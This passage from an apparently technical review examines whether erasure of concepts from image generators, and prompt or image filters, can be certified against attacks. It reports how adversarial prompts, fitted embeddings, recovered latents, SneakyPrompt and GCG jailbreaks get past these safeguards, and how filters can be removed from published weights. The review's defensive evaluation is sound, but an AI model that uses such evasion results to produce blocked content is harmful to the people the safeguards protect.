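
Besides the plain prompts already described, Weng and colleagues tested ESD, UCE and Receler with adversarial prompts, embeddings fitted to reference images by textual inversion, and starting latents that they obtained by running the denoising process backwards from an image of the erased object. They made the embeddings and latents either on the erased generator itself, which requires its weights, or on the public original. A detector found the object in this percentage of images:

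| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding from the original | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding from the erased generator | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Latent from the original, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Latent from the erased generator, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Receler is trained with adversarial prompts, and such prompts do not make it produce the erased object more often. But when it is given a latent from the original generator, the object appears in 79% of its images. UCE does better than ESD on plain prompts but much worse on those latents, so the ranking of methods also depends on the input.

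If a generator produces an airplane from a latent recovered from a picture of one, the output counts as leakage, even though the airplane may have come from the latent, as it can from a half-finished image.

### Word changes

Text has no natural equivalent of adding a little Gaussian noise, so smoothing for text hides, deletes or replaces words at random. For example, suppose the prompt is "a photo of a zebra beside a river at dawn", which has ten words. Before generating each image, the operator keeps two words chosen at random and replaces each of the other eight with a blank mark.

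Now an attacker swaps $d$ of the words for others. If the blanks happen to cover every swapped word, the generator receives exactly what it would have received from the original prompt. In all other cases, the auditor assumes the worst, a zebra every time. With $n$ words in the prompt and $s$ of them left visible, the leakage $h$ of the smoothed generator satisfies

$$h(x') \;\le\; h(x) + 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

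Suppose 10,000 images from the masked prompt contain no zebra. Then $h(x)$ is at most 0.069% with 99.9% confidence. For one swapped word, the fraction is $36/45$ and the bound is 20%. The bound rises to 38% for two words and 53% for three. The certified number of words is the largest $d$ that keeps the bound within the operator's limit, which is two for a limit of 50% and zero for a limit of 1%.

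No choice of mask would meet the 1% limit. Even if only one word stays visible, a single swap adds $1/n$ to the bound. Stable Diffusion 1.4 allows at most 75 word pieces in a prompt, so this adds at least 1.3%.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression to certify language models as classifiers, but fills the blanks with synonyms of the hidden words to keep the text readable. The argument above then no longer holds, because a synonym of the swapped-in word need not be a synonym of the original. *CluCERT* multiplies the added term by a stability factor between 0 and 1. Leaving the blanks empty avoids having to justify such a factor.

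Masking also fails against an attacker who adds a word, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, point out. Their method, which extends one from *RS-Del* (2023), deletes each word independently with probability $p$. In terms of leakage, if the attacker adds $a$ words, removes $b$ and swaps $c$, their theorem gives

$$h(x') \;\le\; p^{\,a-b}\,h(x) + 1 - p^{\,a+c}$$

Deleting words at random and taking a majority vote works well for long texts. On news articles averaging 385 words, Huang and colleagues deleted 95% of the words and still classified 92.1% of the articles correctly, compared with 94.2% without smoothing. The median certificate covered eight arbitrary edits for these articles and two for items averaging 38 words.

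Image prompts are short, and the generator needs most of the words to draw what the user asked for. Deleting each word of a ten-word prompt with 90% probability leaves one word on average and none in 35% of runs. To certify a 1% limit against one added or swapped word, the operator would have to raise that probability above 99%, and about nine images in ten would come from an empty prompt. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate for longer texts, which increased the average certified number of edits by more than half, but short prompts gain the least from this.

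The bound is much tighter, at $h(x)/p^{\,b}$, for an attacker who only removes words, because the full prompt can produce any picture the shortened prompt can when random deletion removes the same words. With half of the words deleted at random and 10,000 clean images, leakage is at most 0.55% after an attacker removes any three words. One audit of a long prompt therefore covers many of its shorter versions.

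Synonym swaps are the other case in which a strict limit is possible. *SAFER* (2020) describes a smoothed classifier that replaces every word with a random member of a fixed list for that word. If each word belongs to exactly one list, synonyms such as "photo" and "picture" share a list and have the same possible replacements, with the same probabilities. Two prompts that differ only by swaps within the lists therefore have identical leakage, however many words the attacker swaps. An operator could also replace each word with one fixed member of its list instead of a random one. The guarantee covers only swaps within the lists, so it does not cover replacing "zebra" with the scientific name *Equus quagga* unless someone has put both on the same list.

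A paraphrase rarely fits inside any of these sets. Turning "a photo of a zebra" into "a photo of a horse with black and white stripes" takes one word swap and five insertions, although the two prompts describe nearly the same picture. Turning it into "a photo of a cobra" takes only one swap, although the animal is completely different. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "a red ball" and "a red bell", which differ by one letter. In their later paper, Huang and colleagues concede that the number of edits is only a proxy for similarity of meaning.

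It may be impossible to certify a generator against every change that preserves a prompt's meaning. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue, with images in mind, that nobody can define similarity of meaning formally enough for a proof. A second neural network could check whether two inputs mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. ProTIP, the test by Zhang and colleagues for random typing errors, uses this kind of check. It counts a misspelled prompt only if CLIP's text encoder gives it an embedding close enough to the original's.

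### A ball in embedding space

Gaussian smoothing, which adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the prompt embedding, gives a certificate for a ball around that embedding. If 10,000 images are generated this way and none shows a zebra, the certificate might read: "With 99.9% confidence, at most 1% of images show a zebra for every embedding within $0.87\sigma$ of the embedding of 'a photo of a zebra'."

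Almost none of that ball corresponds to text. CLIP's text encoder has a vocabulary of 49,408 word pieces, so there are about $10^{352}$ ways to fill the 75 free places in a prompt. This set of prompts is finite, so it takes up no volume in a space of 59,136 dimensions. For a service that accepts only text, the certificate therefore protects against many inputs that nobody can submit, and the operator must add more noise to provide that protection.

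An auditor has to worry about those extra points if a program lets users load their own embeddings. Textual inversion can reach them. When Weng and colleagues fitted embeddings to generators erased with ESD and UCE, the object reappeared in about 90% of images. But a fitted embedding may lie far from the embeddings of all the prompts the auditor tested, and then the ball would not include it either.

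The ball also excludes prompts with the same meaning. Inserting one word near the start of a prompt moves every later word to a new position, which can change most of the 77 vectors in the embedding. Text-CRS certifies word edits by using noise in embedding space, but Huang and colleagues concluded that its certificates allow no edits to texts longer than two words.

More noise would enlarge the ball, but only while the generator can still tell "horse" from "donkey". At that limit, the radius is less than a quarter of the distance between those two prompts. The ball around "zebra" can therefore include a paraphrase only if "horse" and "donkey" are more than four times as far apart as "zebra" and its paraphrase. An auditor could measure these distances on a list of real prompts before running any certificate, and so find out with little effort whether the attempt is worthwhile.

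### A few chosen directions

If the operator adds noise along only ten chosen directions in embedding space, the certificate would read: "For every embedding that differs from this one by at most $0.87\sigma$ along these ten directions, and not at all in any other, at most 1% of images show a zebra."

The words "and not at all in any other" exclude practically every real prompt except the one under test. A shift in a random direction of Stable Diffusion's embedding space has only about 1.3% of its length along any ten chosen directions. Changes of wording are not random, so well-chosen directions should capture far more of them, but the certificate strictly applies only if those directions capture all of a change.

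An auditor can fill part of this gap by testing a list of real prompts and certifying the chosen directions around each one. The auditor can also measure how much of the difference between known paraphrases those directions capture, which is useful evidence but not a proof.

The choice of directions also reflects what the auditor already knows about the concept. Mansi and colleagues allow any number of directions in their definition but use only one in their experiments. They acknowledge that a single direction could miss adversarial prompts that make little sense as text. Automated attacks often produce such prompts, so the certificate may miss the prompts an auditor would most want it to cover.

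### The sampler's starting noise

If the operator draws the starting noise, nobody can choose it, so the auditor can average over it by ordinary sampling. If ten thousand images sampled from a prompt show no zebra, the auditor can certify that "with noise that the operator draws afresh, at most 0.069% of images from this prompt show a zebra".

Many programs let users choose the random seed so they can reproduce a picture. This weakens the guarantee in proportion to the number of seeds a user tries. If a prompt produces a zebra once in a million images, the chance that at least one of 1,000 seeds produces a zebra is at most 0.1%. But once someone finds such a seed, they can publish it with the prompt, and everyone who uses both will get the zebra. An operator can prevent this by refusing to accept seeds.

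Certification is much harder when a user can supply the whole latent, because the bound must then hold for the worst latent, which an attacker may be able to compute, and not just for the average one. Weng and colleagues recovered latents of this kind from images. The empty prompt worked best with them, probably because these edits act mainly on the link between the concept's name and its picture. When the prompt named the object, the rates on latents from the erased generators were lower but still above 50%.

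Smoothing could in principle cover a user-supplied latent $z$. The operator would mix it with fresh noise $\varepsilon$ and start from $a z + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\varepsilon$. For a picture 512 pixels wide, Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 numbers and a typical norm of 128. Compared with pure noise, the user's latent shifts the starting point by $128a/\sqrt{1-a^2}$ standard deviations. To keep this shift within 0.87, $a$ must be below 0.007. At that level the user's latent has practically no influence on the picture, so the operator could simply ignore it.

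Weng and colleagues propose a defence that resembles smoothing. Part-way through denoising, it uses the network's attention maps to find the regions of the latent that respond to the erased concept, and replaces them with Gaussian noise. On latents from the erased generators with an empty prompt, the defence reduced the rate of recovered objects from 93% to 35% for ESD, from 94% to 42% for Receler and from 95% to 54% for UCE. This is a considerable improvement but not a certificate, because the defence adds noise only where it detects the concept, and an attacker may be able to design a latent that escapes detection.

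### Uploaded images

In editing and inpainting, the user uploads a picture for the generator to alter or complete. If that picture already shows a zebra, the result may well show it too, even if the generator can't produce one on its own. A sensible certificate would therefore apply only to uploads that don't contain the concept.

One common type of editor already does most of what smoothing requires. It turns the picture into a latent $z_0$, adds Gaussian noise, and denoises the result under the new prompt. The noisy latent is

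$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. This is the same as adding noise of size $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha)/\bar\alpha}$ to $z_0$ and rescaling. At $\bar\alpha = 0.5$ the noise has size 1, and 10,000 clean edits certify a 1% limit for every latent within 0.87 of the original. At $\bar\alpha = 0.1$, the radius is 2.6. The editor needs no alteration for this, provided that the operator draws the noise.

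These radii are small, because the latents of two unrelated pictures are typically about 180 apart. The certificate protects against someone who makes slight, perhaps invisible changes to a picture the auditor has tested. It does not extend to a different photograph, and probably not to a brighter or cropped copy of the same one. For rotations, Mangal and colleagues note that researchers have instead limited the angle. Brightness and cropping could be handled similarly, by smoothing over the amount of the change.

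Users of an image editor usually control both the prompt and the picture. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* proves that separate certificates for text and image do not combine into a certificate for changes to both. For example, with Gaussian noise on both inputs and 10,000 clean images, a shift of one standard deviation in either the picture or the prompt embedding alone allows leakage of at most 1.4%. Making both shifts moves the input $\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations in the combined space, where the bound is 3.7%.

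The same paper gives an exact bound for word changes combined with Gaussian noise on the other input. In a test on census records, which mix numbers with categories, the certificates covered numerical changes of up to 1.9 when every category stayed fixed, but no more than 0.75 when two categories could also change. An operator who lets users vary more things at once therefore gets a smaller certified range for each.

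### Changes to the weights

No certificate can cover unlimited changes to the weights, because anyone who has them could replace them with the original generator's weights. Tae, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *Concept Score Relearning* that further changes to the weights restored erased concepts in both Stable Diffusion and Flux.

A certificate could still cover small changes. Qi and colleagues note that earlier work had moved smoothing from the inputs of small classifiers to their weights. They then adapted this method to watermarks in image generators. A certificate for erasure would read: "If the operator adds noise of size $\sigma$ to the weights before generating each image, then at most 1% of images from this prompt show a zebra, even after any change to the weights of length up to $0.87\sigma$."

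The original generator limits how large this radius can be. Suppose that under the same noise it draws a zebra in 90% of images, while the erased generator does so in at most 0.069%. By the smoothness lemma, the two sets of weights must be at least $4.48\sigma$ apart. The certified radius therefore extends less than a fifth of the way from the erased weights back to the original ones. An edit that changes the weights only slightly allows only a very small radius. The operator could choose a larger $\sigma$, but the noise would then start to ruin the original generator's zebras too, and images without zebras would be little evidence that the erasure worked.

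Even accidental changes to the weights are likely to be too large for a certificate to cover. The denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 860 million weights, so a change spread evenly across them can be at most about $0.00003\sigma$ per weight. If the network tolerates noise with $\sigma$ equal to 1% of a typical weight, the limit is about 0.00003% of that weight. Storing the weights as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changes each one by roughly 0.02%, which is hundreds of times more than the limit. An operator who compresses a generator should therefore audit the compressed version separately.

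### Whether a certified radius amounts to security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that today's certificates for classifiers may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that a certified radius measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the present label is right, so even an input that an attacker has already manipulated can have a certificate. They describe a useless classifier that gives the same answer for every input with a score of 0.75 and therefore receives a certificate everywhere.

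This objection is weaker when the certificate covers the absence of a concept. A classifier's certificate shows only that its answer is stable, but a bound on leakage limits what the operator wants to prevent. However, a generator that produces only grey images would pass at every prompt, so the audit needs a separate test of image quality.

Cullen and colleagues' argument that an attacker doesn't have to measure changes in the same way as the auditor also applies in full. Changing every number in a Stable Diffusion embedding by 1% of $\sigma$ moves it by $2.4\sigma$, well outside a radius of $0.87\sigma$. Weng and colleagues' results show the same problem on a larger scale, since Receler resisted adversarial prompts but not chosen latents. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can learn from published certificates where not to look, and that a "guarantee" may lead a company to neglect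 its other defences.

Mangal and colleagues had defended certificates two years earlier. They regard resistance to small, precisely defined changes as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses, not as a complete defence. Within the stated set of changes, a certificate also ends the contest between attackers and defenders, because it holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but they still worry, mostly about how people will understand it.

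Both sides seem right to me about different things, and an operator can address their disagreement by restricting what users can submit. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that check each incoming input and, if no certificate covers it, reject it or pass it to a person. An image service could likewise refuse uploaded latents and embeddings, sample all noise itself, and accept only prompts built from a vocabulary it has audited. The certificate would then cover everything users can do, but the product would be much less flexible. Someone who publishes the model's weights cannot enforce these restrictions on the people who download them.

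In the table below, the figures assume 10,000 clean images at the tested prompt or picture and 99.9% confidence.

| What may vary | Tool | What a certificate could promise | What lies outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | Random masking or deletion | At most 38% leakage after any two swaps in ten words | Most paraphrases |
| | Fixed synonym lists | The same leakage after any swaps within the lists | Words missing from the lists |
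| Prompt embedding, in any direction | Gaussian noise on the embedding | At most 1% within $0.87\sigma$ | Distant embeddings, including those of many paraphrases |
| Prompt embedding, in a few directions | Gaussian noise along those directions | At most 1% within $0.87\sigma$ along them | Any movement in other directions, hence nearly all other prompts |
| Starting noise | Ordinary sampling | At most 0.069% if the operator draws the noise | Latents or seeds that the user chooses |
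| Uploaded image | Gaussian noise on its latent | At most 1% within 0.87, for an equal mix of image and noise | Other pictures, and simultaneous changes to the prompt |
| Weights | Gaussian noise on the weights | At most 1% within $0.87\sigma$, if the operator adds the noise | Retraining, and anyone who leaves out the noise |

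## Certifying a filter instead of the generator

An operator can also leave the generator unchanged and add a filter, a classifier that blocks forbidden prompts before generation or forbidden images afterwards. Classifier certificates apply directly to a filter, because it returns a label, "block" or "allow", and the operator only needs that label to stay the same. After 10,000 unanimous samples, a smoothed filter therefore has the majority-vote radius of $3.20\sigma$, compared with $0.87\sigma$ for a smoothed generator with a 1% leakage limit.

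### An image filter with a certificate

Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, present an image filter based on CLIP, which turns both pictures and phrases into embeddings. Stable Diffusion's own checker probably blocks an image when its embedding is too close to that of a forbidden concept. An attacker can get past such a checker by moving the embedding away from the concept in any direction. Espresso also compares the image with an acceptable counterpart, such as "robot" for "R2D2" or "peaceful" for "violence". If $\hat x$ is the embedding of the image, $\hat c_u$ that of the unacceptable concept and $\hat c_a$ that of the acceptable one, the score is

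$$g(\hat x) = \frac{e^{\tau\cos(\hat x,\,\hat c_u)}}{e^{\tau\cos(\hat x,\,\hat c_u)} + e^{\tau\cos(\hat x,\,\hat c_a)}}$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and $\tau$ is 100. If the score exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$, the user gets a replacement picture. With a threshold of 50%, the filter blocks every image that is closer in angle to the unacceptable concept than to the acceptable one. A gap of only 0.05 between the two cosines gives a score of 99.3%. Das and colleagues also fine-tune CLIP to push the two concepts further apart.

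Their theorem assumes an attacker who can add noise $\delta$ directly to the embedding of an image that the filter blocks. Slightly rearranged, it guarantees that the filter still blocks the image as long as

$$\|\delta\| \;\le\; \frac{2(g-\Gamma)}{\tau + 2(g-\Gamma)}\,\|\hat x\|$$

The proof limits how fast the score can change:

1. A cosine depends only on direction. Moving an embedding of length $\|\hat x\|$ therefore changes each cosine at a rate of at most $1/\|\hat x\|$.
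2. The score changes at most a quarter as fast as either exponent. With two exponents, each equal to $\tau$ times a cosine, its rate of change is at most $\tau/(2\|\hat x\|)$.
3. Noise can shorten the embedding to $\|\hat x\| - \|\delta\|$, where angles change faster. The total change in the score is therefore at most $\tau\|\delta\| / \big(2(\|\hat x\| - \|\delta\|)\big)$.
4. The label cannot flip while this change is at most $g - \Gamma$. Solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives the theorem.

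Das and colleagues report certified radii below 0.15 for all concepts. The embeddings have a mean norm of 17, so the guarantee covers only shifts of less than 1% of an embedding's length. With a threshold of 50%, the formula can't give a radius above 0.17 at that norm, however confident the filter is.

Das and colleagues consider their bound loose because acceptable and unacceptable images lie at least 7 apart. But an attacker only has to cross the filter's decision boundary, which may be much closer than the nearest acceptable image. Das and colleagues found shifts as small as 0.028 that could evade the version without fine-tuning.

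For a threshold of 50%, the exact distance to the boundary is easy to calculate. The embeddings at equal angles to both concepts form a flat surface through the origin. If $\bar c_u$ and $\bar c_a$ are the two text embeddings scaled to length 1, the distance from the image to that surface is

$$\|\hat x\|\;\frac{\cos(\hat x,\hat c_u) - \cos(\hat x,\hat c_a)}{\|\bar c_u - \bar c_a\|}$$

The denominator is at most 2, so for an embedding of length 17 and a cosine gap of 0.05, the distance is at least 0.425, about two and a half times the theorem's 0.166. If the cosine similarity between the two concepts is 0.8, the distance is 1.34.

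### From embeddings back to prompts

Even an exact radius would cover only changes to the embedding, but a user of an image service can change only the prompt. A new prompt produces a new picture, and the theorem doesn't limit how far the new picture's embedding can be from the old picture's.

Das and colleagues argue that this makes real attackers weaker than the one in the theorem. They altered unacceptable images until the filter passed them, then searched for prompts that would reproduce the altered images. The images generated from those prompts looked very different from the altered ones and didn't evade the filter. This preliminary test is some evidence that one indirect attack is difficult, but it doesn't supply the missing part of the proof.

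*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) supplies part of it by certifying how far an image's embedding can turn when someone changes the pixels by a limited amount. The method works with CLIP and uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image. One of its main measures is the share of images whose embeddings keep a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. To stay within Espresso's radius of 0.15, the similarity would have to be above 0.9999. Even a certificate that strong would cover only slight alterations of a picture the auditor has already tested.

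### Images the filter misses

The theorem applies only to images that the filter already blocks. The next table gives the percentage of unacceptable images that Espresso and an earlier filter, Unsafe Diffusion, let through. It also gives the percentage of harmless images that Espresso blocked. SneakyPrompt is an attack designed to get past filters.

| Concept | Espresso misses | Unsafe Diffusion misses | Espresso misses under SneakyPrompt | Harmless images Espresso blocks |
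|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 14 | 39 | 40 | 1 |
| Violence | 20 | 90 | 14 | 8 |
| Hateful | 42 | 100 | 15 | 6 |
| Disturbing | 53 | 89 | 70 | 1 |

Espresso is clearly the better filter on ordinary prompts, but it still misses about one nude image in seven. These misses don't contradict the theorem. The proof also applies in the other direction, so if the filter wrongly passes a nude image with a very low score, small amounts of noise won't correct the mistake.

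For a bound on leakage, an auditor can treat the generator and the filter as one system. A failure is then an image that shows the concept and passes the filter:

$$\Pr_\xi\big[\,O(g(x,\xi)) = 1 \ \text{ and the filter passes } g(x,\xi)\,\big]$$

Here $g(x,\xi)$ is again the generator's image. Ordinary sampling bounds this probability for a prompt or a distribution of prompts, without any theorem about embeddings. The judge that counts the failures must be separate from the filter, since the filter has already classified the images it passed as acceptable.

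### Erase-and-check

A prompt filter can have a guarantee about the text users type. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents one for language models, whose safeguards often fail when an attacker adds meaningless words to a harmful request. Its procedure, erase-and-check, deletes pieces of the prompt, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

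Suppose the filter flags "a photo of a zebra", and an attacker appends up to $d$ tokens (words or word pieces) that make the filter pass the longer prompt. Erase-and-check removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to $d$. One of the remainders is exactly "a photo of a zebra", which the filter flags, so the procedure blocks the prompt. For a distribution $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful prompts $P$ and any added text $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens,

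$$\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\big[\text{erase-and-check blocks } P+\alpha\big] \;\ge\; \Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\big[\text{the filter flags } P\big]$$

This holds for any filter and any attack algorithm, and an auditor can calculate the right-hand side without adversarial prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified detection of 92% of 520 harmful prompts. With DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, they certified detection of all 120 test prompts. By the zero-hit formula, 120 successes are consistent with a miss rate of up to 2.5% at 95% confidence, if new prompts resemble the test set.

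Erase-and-check is a big improvement on random deletion, which had to remove nearly the whole prompt to certify a 1% limit against one added word. It can allow for 20 added tokens, and a prompt it blocks produces no image. It also does better than a majority vote over the same remainders, which Kumar and colleagues prove can certify at most $d/2$ added tokens. The vote is weaker because it must protect both labels, even though attackers have little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful.

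The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. For a prompt of 30 tokens after the attack, and up to 20 added tokens, the procedure must check this many different versions:

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 1.05 billion |

On one graphics processor, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt for a block of up to 30 tokens. It took 4.6 seconds for up to four scattered tokens and 28 seconds for up to six.

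More checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of flagging a harmless text, 21 checks would block 2% of harmless prompts and 411 would block 34%. The checks are not independent in practice, and Kumar and colleagues kept false alarms low by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless prompts. DistilBERT then passed about 98% of harmless prompts when it allowed for an added block of 30 tokens. Llama 2, without this training, passed 97% when it allowed for added endings of up to 20 tokens, but its pass rate fell faster when the added text could be anywhere in the prompt.

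Some false alarms would remain even with a perfect filter. "A zebra crossing in the rain" is a harmless prompt, but erase-and-check blocks it because deleting "crossing" leaves "a zebra in the rain". This could be a serious nuisance for image prompts, which are short and where one word often changes the meaning. The guarantee also covers only text that the attacker adds. If the attacker replaces "a zebra" with "a horse with black and white stripes", no deletion restores the original.

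### Certified prompt defences in 2026

Certified Semantic Smoothing is a more recent defence for language models, meant to cover replaced words as well. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide a random part of the user's request from the model, always leaving the fixed instructions around it visible, and record whether the model refuses or complies. They repeat this up to 100,000 times with different parts hidden and follow the majority. They also fine-tune the model, Llama-3-8B, to judge incomplete requests correctly.

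With 70% of the tokens visible, an automated attack called GCG succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 84.2% on the unprotected model. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. Cheng and colleagues report that the certificate covers an average of 14.6 arbitrary token changes.

That last figure can't be right. If 70% of the tokens are visible in each copy, an attacker who changes one token affects 70% of the copies and could change all of those votes. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, had already proved the correct bound for images with hidden pixels, which is the same as the masking bound for prompts. The vote share of any label changes by at most $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the chance that all the changed tokens are hidden.

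A majority is safe only if the winning share minus this change is still above one half. This requires $1-\rho$ below 50%, so even a unanimous vote certifies nothing unless more than half of the tokens are hidden. The theorem that Cheng and colleagues print asks for a lead of $1-2\rho$ over the other label, but their own proof arrives at $2-2\rho$. Even the printed condition would allow at most seven changes at 70% visibility with 100,000 copies. Their results under GCG, next to the limit that follows from the proof:

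| Tokens visible | Attack success | Accuracy on harmless tasks | Average radius reported | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2% | 94.1% | 14.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 86.5% | 18.4 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 68.2% | 22.5 | 1 |

The low attack rates may well be real, but they are ordinary attack success rates, not guarantees. A valid certificate would require masking far more of each request. Levine and Feizi kept 45 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits, which let them certify robustness to a median of eight changed pixels. Digits remain recognisable with about 6% of their pixels, but few requests would still make sense with the same share of their words.

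Other defences described as certified or guaranteed depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, an earlier method that alters random characters and takes a vote, assumes that an adversarial prompt always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) says this rarely holds in practice, and proposes assuming instead that the attack fails with at least a stated probability, estimated from known attacks.

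In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) scramble copies of a prompt and then repair each one with operations such as spell-checking and paraphrasing. By their theorem, a vote over 100 copies blocks a prompt with 99% probability if the model refuses each copy at least 65% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the guarantee does not apply to a new attack that lowers the refusal rate to 40%.

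In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) ask whether a prompt filter flags a whole region of harmful prompts, including ones nobody has tested. They take the internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts, draw boxes around them, and calculate the lowest score the filter gives anywhere in each box. For all three filters they trained, every arrangement of boxes contained points that the filter would pass.

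These points may not be successful attacks, because a box also contains representations that no text produces, and Kezins and colleagues could not convert the points back into prompts. The boxes can also be too small. For the filter based on Llama 3.1, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts held back for testing. Certifying a region of meaning is therefore as difficult for a filter as for a generator.

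### Choosing between a filter and an erasure

A filter has considerable advantages for a company that runs the generator on its own computers. It doesn't damage the generator's other pictures, it can be replaced when a better one appears, and Espresso added only about 0.01% to the generation time. A prompt filter with erase-and-check can also offer a worst-case guarantee against added text, which no erasure method described so far can match. But filters miss unfamiliar phrasings and images, including combinations of concepts absent from their training.

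A filter's guarantee no longer holds once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads the generator can remove the filter with a small change to the code. A certificate that relies on added noise is lost just as easily. An erasure is part of the weights, so the downloaded copy keeps it. A leakage bound from ordinary sampling also remains valid for that copy if the user keeps the same sampler settings and the prompts follow the tested distribution. Erasure therefore protects people who use the model as published, including those who would otherwise receive forbidden images by accident, but it doesn't stop someone who is willing to retrain the model.

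A hosted service can use both an erased generator and a filter. If the generator leaks in 1% of images and the filter misses 14% of unacceptable images, multiplying the two gives a combined leak rate of 0.14%. But the leaked images may be the odd, partial ones that the filter fails to recognise, in which case the combined rate could be as high as 1%. The auditor should therefore sample the output of the whole system instead of multiplying separate figures.

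## A certificate for erased models: the 2026 leakage bound

In September 2026, Mansi and colleagues proposed a certificate for erased generators that needs no filter or added noise. It combines ordinary sampling with two classifiers, one for prompt embeddings and one for images, to produce a single upper bound on leakage. They calculated this bound for six erasure methods and concluded that attacks miss much of the remaining risk. The theorem is valid under its assumptions, but it covers far fewer inputs than the paper's wording suggests, and some of the published bounds are lower than the theorem appears to allow.

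### The quantity and the audit

The paper first defines total leakage as an average over the sampler's noise and a distribution of embeddings in the neighbourhood $\mathcal{S}_r(c)$. It then defines a certificate as an upper bound $\hat B$ on that leakage, calculated from samples, that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The auditor has no oracle, and an embedding that has moved may no longer describe the concept at all. Mansi and colleagues therefore check the text and the image separately:

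1. They train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell prompts about the concept from unrelated prompts. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction $\hat d$ in embedding space.
2. They steer each test prompt, which means moving its embedding $x$ along that direction to $x - s\,(x\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$. With $s=0$ nothing changes, and with $s=1$ the embedding loses everything it had in that direction.
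3. A second linear classifier, the embedding classifier, checks whether the steered embedding still contains the concept. If it can't confirm this, the steering has failed.
4. The generator makes images from confirmed embeddings, with fresh noise each time. A third linear classifier, the pixel classifier, works on CLIP embeddings of these images and flags those that seem to show the concept.

The distances $s$ are random, but they lie close to the point where the embedding classifier's label for that prompt changes. The audit therefore concentrates on embeddings at the edge of the concept rather than typical requests for it.

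Mansi and colleagues first tried to find the direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder distorted the images even before any steering, so they switched to the probe.

### Adding up four rates

The certificate needs four measured rates. The paper works through an example on SDXL-Turbo, a generator that needs only a few denoising steps, before any erasure. The concept is violence, and the samples come from 714 test prompts:

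| Measured rate | Symbol | Samples | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed steering | $\hat p_{\text{prompt}}$ | 138,156 | 26.8% | 0.5 points |
| Errors of the embedding classifier | $\hat e_1$ | 138,156 | 13.4% | 0.5 points |
| Flagged images | $\hat p_{\text{unet}}$ | 12,270 | 15.8% | 1.5 points |
| Errors of the pixel classifier | $\hat e_2$ | 12,270 | 13.7% | 1.5 points |

The proof combines them in four steps:

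1. A leak can follow either failed or successful steering. The proof counts every failed attempt as a leak, so total leakage is at most the true rate of failed steering plus the true leakage from confirmed embeddings.
2. The rate at which a classifier gives some verdict differs from the true rate by at most the classifier's error rate. The auditor therefore adds both error rates.
3. Hoeffding's inequality supplies a margin for each of the four measurements.
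4. Each margin has a small chance of being too narrow: 0.1% for the two text measurements and 0.4% for the two image measurements. These chances add up to 1%, so all four margins hold together with at least 99% confidence.

The margins total 4 points, and the bound is

$$\hat B = \hat p_{\text{prompt}} + \hat p_{\text{unet}} + \hat e_1 + \hat e_2 + 0.040$$

In the example, failed steering and flagged images add up to 0.426. The classifier errors and margins add an allowance of 0.311, which brings the total to 0.737, so with 99% confidence the leakage is at most 73.7%.

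Mansi and colleagues call this bound loose, as one would expect before any erasure, but erasure can reduce only a small part of it. Suppose an edit removed all violence from the images, and the pixel classifier then flagged none of them. If the other three rates stayed the same, the bound would still be 57.9%, even for a generator that produced only grey images.

Most of that remainder comes from the text side and doesn't depend on how well the concept was erased. Steering involves only the text encoder and the probe, so editing the denoising network can't change how often it fails. Treating these failures as leaks keeps the bound valid but makes it much looser.

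An auditor could avoid this by generating an image from every steered embedding, confirmed or not, and using only the pixel classifier. If the classifier flagged 15.8% of these images and had the same error rate, the bound would be 32.5%.

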